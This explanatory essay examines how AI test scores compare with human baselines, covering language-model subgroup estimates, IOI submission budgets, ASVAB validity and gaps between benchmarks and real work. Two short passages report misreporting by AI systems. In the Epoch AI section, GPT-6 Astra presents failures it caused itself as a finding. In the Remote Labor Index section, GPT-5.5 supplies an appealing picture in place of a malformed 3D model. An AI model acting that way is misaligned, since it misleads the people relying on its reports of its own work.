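On ICAR, the subgroups' own success rates were off by 6.8 points on average, and correcting them with language models helped. On TIMSS, the language models' estimates tracked the true rates less closely than the unadjusted subgroup results did, so the unadjusted results were a better guide to which questions were hardest for everyone.

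Estimating results for the whole world is harder than this check, because each subgroup was part of the full sample it was supposed to predict, whereas most people in the world belong to no group in the data. The world estimates also can't be compared with a true answer. Romero and colleagues acknowledge that language models have Western and English-speaking biases and that the errors on TIMSS grew with cultural distance. The groups with the least test data are therefore likely to get the worst estimates.

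The logarithm also magnifies errors on hard questions, which are the ones that separate strong AI systems from people. With B = 10 and an error of 3 percentage points, about the best result on ICAR, the level changes by only about 0.02 if the true share is 70 percent. If the true share is 5 percent, the estimate could be anywhere from 2 to 8 percent, and the level anywhere from 1.7 to 1.1. An error of 12 points would make the level of such a question meaningless.

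Steps on different scales also aren't equal. Romero and colleagues fitted B to their estimates and got about 5 for knowledge, 17 for attention and 32 for volume (the amount of material in a task). Moving up one level in knowledge therefore cuts the share of people who succeed to about a fifth, while moving up one level in volume cuts it to about one thirty-second. For comprehension, B was close to 1, so questions rated as more demanding were hardly any harder for people. For social cognition, questions rated as harder came out as easier, probably because there were too few examples.

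The best argument for the method is that researchers who use other baselines also extrapolate, usually without saying so. A developer who tests 30 graduates and writes that a model beats "humans" has assumed that graduates perform like everyone else. Romero and colleagues state their adjustment, so other researchers can test and improve it. But using a language model in place of the missing people is currently too unreliable to support a claim about the world's top 1 percent. Testing even a few hundred people from poorly represented countries would show more about the size of the error than another round of estimates.

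### Testing against a fixed standard

A developer can also describe what a system does without ranking it against anyone. Burden calls this capability-oriented evaluation and illustrates it with mazes. An ordinary benchmark score is the percentage of mazes a system solves, which depends on how many are easy. A capability-oriented score might be the size of the largest maze the system can reliably solve. That score should stay the same if someone adds a hundred easy mazes, and it doesn't depend on which people were available for testing.

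He prefers such results mainly because evaluation is supposed to predict performance on new tasks. If a system reliably solves mazes up to 20 squares wide, a user can expect it to solve one that is 15 squares wide and should be less sure about one that is 40. The user could not make these predictions from knowing only that the system beat 70 percent of a group of people.

It is hard to find a measure like width for other abilities. Maze size is easy to count, but no one has an equally simple scale for how hard it is to diagnose a failed virus experiment. The measure also has to predict where the system fails. Burden gives the example of a chess program that defeats a world champion but loses to an amateur. The strength of its opponents would be a poor guide to that program's ability.

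Results on fixed standards are also hard to compare with one another. Romero and colleagues point out that a count of numbers remembered and a level of metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) have no common unit. The share of people who reach each standard can provide one.

Without a human comparison, readers may not know whether a result is remarkable. "Solves mazes 20 squares wide" could describe something most children can do or hardly anyone can. Employers want to know whether a system can do work that people now do, and biosecurity officials want to know whether its knowledge exceeds that of the people who might misuse it. A developer can answer such questions by reporting the standard the system met and the share of a named group that also met it, for example "reliably solves mazes 20 squares wide, as did 12 of the 40 adults we tested". The part about the mazes still holds if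 the test later changes, and readers can see how few people were in the comparison group.

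## Test conditions and what a score predicts

An AI system's percentile can be wrong even when the human scores come from the right people at the right date, because the system may have taken the test under different conditions. A correct percentile is useful mainly for what it predicts about other work, and researchers have checked such predictions mostly in people.

### Supervised and unsupervised tests

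Military applicants can take the ASVAB at a supervised test site, where each part has its own time limit. They can also take an unsupervised version anywhere, and its only time limit is three days. An unsupervised score counts toward enlistment only if the applicant confirms it on a short supervised test. Hellerstein and colleagues report that the Defense Department has ruled out unsupervised testing for setting national norms because a key group of test-takers scores higher without supervision.

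It is unclear whether video supervision gives the same scores as in-person supervision. Hellerstein and colleagues found only studies that did not randomly assign people to the two conditions, so differences between the groups could explain any difference in scores. They suggested a randomized experiment. They also advised against giving the 18-to-23-year-olds in a new norming sample extra time or other accommodations, because enlistment applicants get none.

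If a change in supervision can make a norms table unusable, the conditions of many AI tests are a serious problem. An AI system may write thousands of answers to one question, use a large amount of computation, or have been trained on the question.

### One system, two ranks at the informatics olympiad

OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the company's paper on the system, says o1-ioi had the same conditions as the contestants, with ten hours for six problems and up to 50 submissions per problem. For each problem, the system wrote 10,000 candidate programs, grouped those that gave identical outputs on test inputs, and ranked the groups to choose which programs to submit.

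| System | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | 50, chosen at random | 156 | Not reported |
| o1-ioi | 50, chosen by its selection method | 213 | 49th percentile |
| o1-ioi | 10,000 | 362.14 | Just above the gold cutoff of about 360 |
| o3, a later model | 50, chosen from 1,024 | 395.64 | Above the gold cutoff |

About one contestant in twelve wins gold, so relaxing the submission limit raised o1-ioi from the middle of the field to roughly the 92nd percentile. The IOI credits contestants with their best result on each part of a problem, so extra submissions can't hurt. Suppose only one in 1,000 of a system's programs is correct. The chance that n randomly chosen programs include a correct one is

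1 − 0.999ⁿ

which is about 5 percent for 50 programs and more than 99.99 percent for 10,000. With 10,000 submissions, the official grader finds the correct program. With 50, the system has to do most of that work itself, as a contestant does.

The 49th percentile is therefore the better comparison with people, though still an imperfect one. The rules limit submissions but not drafts, and no student could write 10,000 programs in ten hours. If a computer's speed counts as part of its ability, the percentile describes the model together with the computing power it used, so a developer should report that too. OpenAI's o3 needed about a tenth as many drafts, which makes its gold-level score more convincing.

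The budget also affects the scores of models that anyone can download. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) reached gold level on the 2025 problems by generating many programs, grouping them by behavior and ranking the groups. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports a score of 439.28 on the same problems with at most 2,000 generated programs per part of a problem, and 507.66 with up to 5,000. The score with the smaller budget was less than one point above the gold cutoff of 438.30.

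### Single answers, added software and familiar questions

Test conditions can also put the AI system at a disadvantage. *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming* (2026) compared GPT-5.5 with human contestants on three IOI tasks. The model submitted one program at a time and got no feedback, while the contestants had five hours for three tasks and 50 submissions for each. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.5's average score was 28.6 points above the average contestant's on one task and below it on the other two.

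These results are weak evidence of how GPT-5.5 would rank in a real contest. A system built mainly on its successor, GPT-5.6, got full marks on the 2026 IOI problems. The single-answer results are more relevant to someone who asks a model for a program and uses the first one it writes. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) found that models could earn medal-level IOI scores even though their success rate on a single attempt was fairly low.

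A model's score can also depend on the *harness*, the software that connects the model to the test. When ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 games, the model scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness and 99.9 percent with a "Provider Adapter", according to the news site EconoTimes (2026).

The fairer comparison with people depends on what the added software does. Human players remember their earlier moves without help, so software that helps a model keep track of a game may only remove a handicap. Software that contained hints about the games would give the model an advantage the players didn't have.

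Seeing questions in advance is a problem for both people and AI. The Defense Department has reused ASVAB forms in several studies, so Hellerstein and colleagues advise restricting access to the questions. Contest problems usually appear online with solutions. OpenAI tested its models on Codeforces contests held after their training data ended, and also searched for signs that the models had seen the problems.

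GPT-5.5's scores fell from the 2022 IOI task to the 2024 task and again to the 2025 task. The model may have memorized solutions to the older tasks, or the newer tasks may be harder. Three tasks are too few to tell.

### How well the AFQT predicts job performance

In the late 1970s, Congress worried that the military was spending heavily to recruit high scorers without much evidence that they made better soldiers. The Official ASVAB website describes the resulting research, the Joint-Service Job Performance Measurement Project. Researchers watched service members carry out tasks from their own jobs, scored their performance, and compared it with their ASVAB scores.

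The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) gives the correlations between AFQT scores and hands-on performance in 23 jobs. A correlation of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Job | Correlation among people in the job | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Avionic communications specialist | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Marine machinegunner | 0.49 | 0.66 |
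| Army administrative specialist | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Army infantryman | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Army vehicle and generator mechanic | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Median of all 23 jobs | 0.26 | 0.38 |

The correction is for *range restriction*. The researchers could test only people the military had already selected, whose AFQT scores varied less than applicants' scores, and this lowers the correlation. The corrected figures estimate the correlation in a less selected group, assuming that performance rises linearly with AFQT score.

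With a correlation of 0.38, if both measures follow a bell curve, people at the 70th AFQT percentile will on average be at about the 58th percentile of job performance. One of them would outperform someone from the 30th AFQT percentile about 62 percent of the time. AFQT scores are therefore useful to an organization choosing among hundreds of thousands of applicants, but they are weak evidence about any one recruit. The predictive standards that the military considered in the 2004 renorming depend on this relationship.

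The groups still differed substantially. Among 7,093 service members, those with AFQT scores of 65 or higher did slightly better in their first year than those with scores of 30 or lower did after more than three years.

ASVAB scores also predict success in training. They generally predict scores on written tests of job knowledge better than hands-on performance, perhaps partly because the ASVAB also consists of answering questions. Official ASVAB reports a correlation of 0.69 between ASVAB scores and the "core technical proficiency" of soldiers in their second tour. That figure isn't comparable with 0.38, because it uses combinations of ASVAB scores chosen to predict proficiency, and the proficiency measure includes written tests.

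### Why the prediction may fail for a model

Even for people, how well a test score predicts performance depends on the task. Among Marine riflemen, an ASVAB score called General Technical had a correlation of 0.51 with land navigation, 0.13 with live rifle fire and 0.02 with throwing hand grenades.

A test can predict performance that relies on abilities it doesn't measure, because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others. Suppose that job performance J depends on a tested ability T and an untested ability U, such as noticing one's own mistakes. All three are in standard deviations from the human average:

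J = 0.3T + 0.5U + luck

Suppose also that people with a tested ability of T have an average U of 0.5T. Their expected performance is then 0.3T + 0.25T = 0.55T. Someone two standard deviations above average on the test should be 1.1 standard deviations above average at the job, or at about the 86th percentile.

An AI model with the same test score can have a very different U. If its U is −1, its expected performance is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, or about the 54th percentile of people. If its U is 3, its expected performance is 0.6 + 1.5 = 2.1, or about the 98th. An employer who relies on the human correlation could therefore expect too much or too little of the model.

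Studies of people also can't show the importance of abilities that everyone in the study has. All the soldiers could remember what they had done the day before, so differences in their performance couldn't show how much the job depended on that ability. A model that loses track of a long project might fail at work for a reason that never appeared in the human data.

Current models have uneven abilities. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 often performs at the level of a human expert but is still well behind people on important parts of many tasks. He adds that the gaps are no longer mainly simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

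### Two models with similar benchmark scores

Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks from its own work and grades the results by the standards it applies to its employees. In its October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both met 65 percent of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). They also had similar scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

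The next versions also had similar index scores, but their results at work differed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

An overall index can hide such differences. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 on the index and Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Astra had 164 and Fable 167. The work tasks also required judgment that is hard to grade automatically. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped answer length so low that 22 percent of runs produced no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

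The 17-point gap is uncertain because there were few tasks. Suppose the November round also had 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error of the average gap would be 25 / √11, or about 7.5 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 30 points.

Testing models on different work can also reverse their ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite doing poorly at software engineering. An employer would learn more from the results in the relevant field than from either overall ranking.

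### Evidence that test scores do track practical ability

Across several generations of models, higher test scores have usually come with better practical work. OpenAI's paper compares four of its models on Codeforces contests and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that involve fixing real software problems. Each model did better than the one before on both:

| Step | Gain in Codeforces percentile | Gain in Codeforces rating | Gain on SWE-bench Verified |
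|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | 51 points | 450 | 8.1 points |
| o1-preview to o1 | 27 points | 415 | 8.6 points |
| o1 to o3 | 10.8 points | 1,051 | 22.8 points |

The ratings tracked the practical gains well. Each gain of about one point on SWE-bench Verified came with a gain of 46 to 56 rating points. The percentiles ranked the models correctly but badly misrepresented the size of the gains. The largest gain in fixing software came with the smallest gain in percentile, because o1 was already at the 89th percentile, which left little room to rise. However, all four models came from one company, and both tests involve programming.

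The Remote Labor Index provides newer evidence from a wider range of work. It tests whether AI systems can complete paid freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and data analysis, to a standard a client would accept. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to 16.1 percent in July 2026, achieved by Claude Fable 5. In the July results, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 8.3 percent of the projects and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3 percent.

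People judged GPT-4's bar exam essays, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* concludes that human judges are still necessary for this work. For one architecture project, it shows an attractive picture of a bathroom that GPT-5.5 made with an image generator and supplied beside its actual 3D model, which was malformed.

These results are compatible with Epoch AI's. Models from different generations differ greatly in ability, so a test can usually rank them. The leading models at any one time have similar scores, which is another case of range restriction, and the remaining differences between them depend more on what the test leaves out. Even among people, two recruits with identical AFQT scores would typically differ by about one standard deviation in job performance if the correlation between score and performance were 0.38.

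A test can rank models correctly and still be a poor guide to how much work they can do. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring higher than 98.9 percent of the contestants, but it completed fewer than one in six of the freelance projects.
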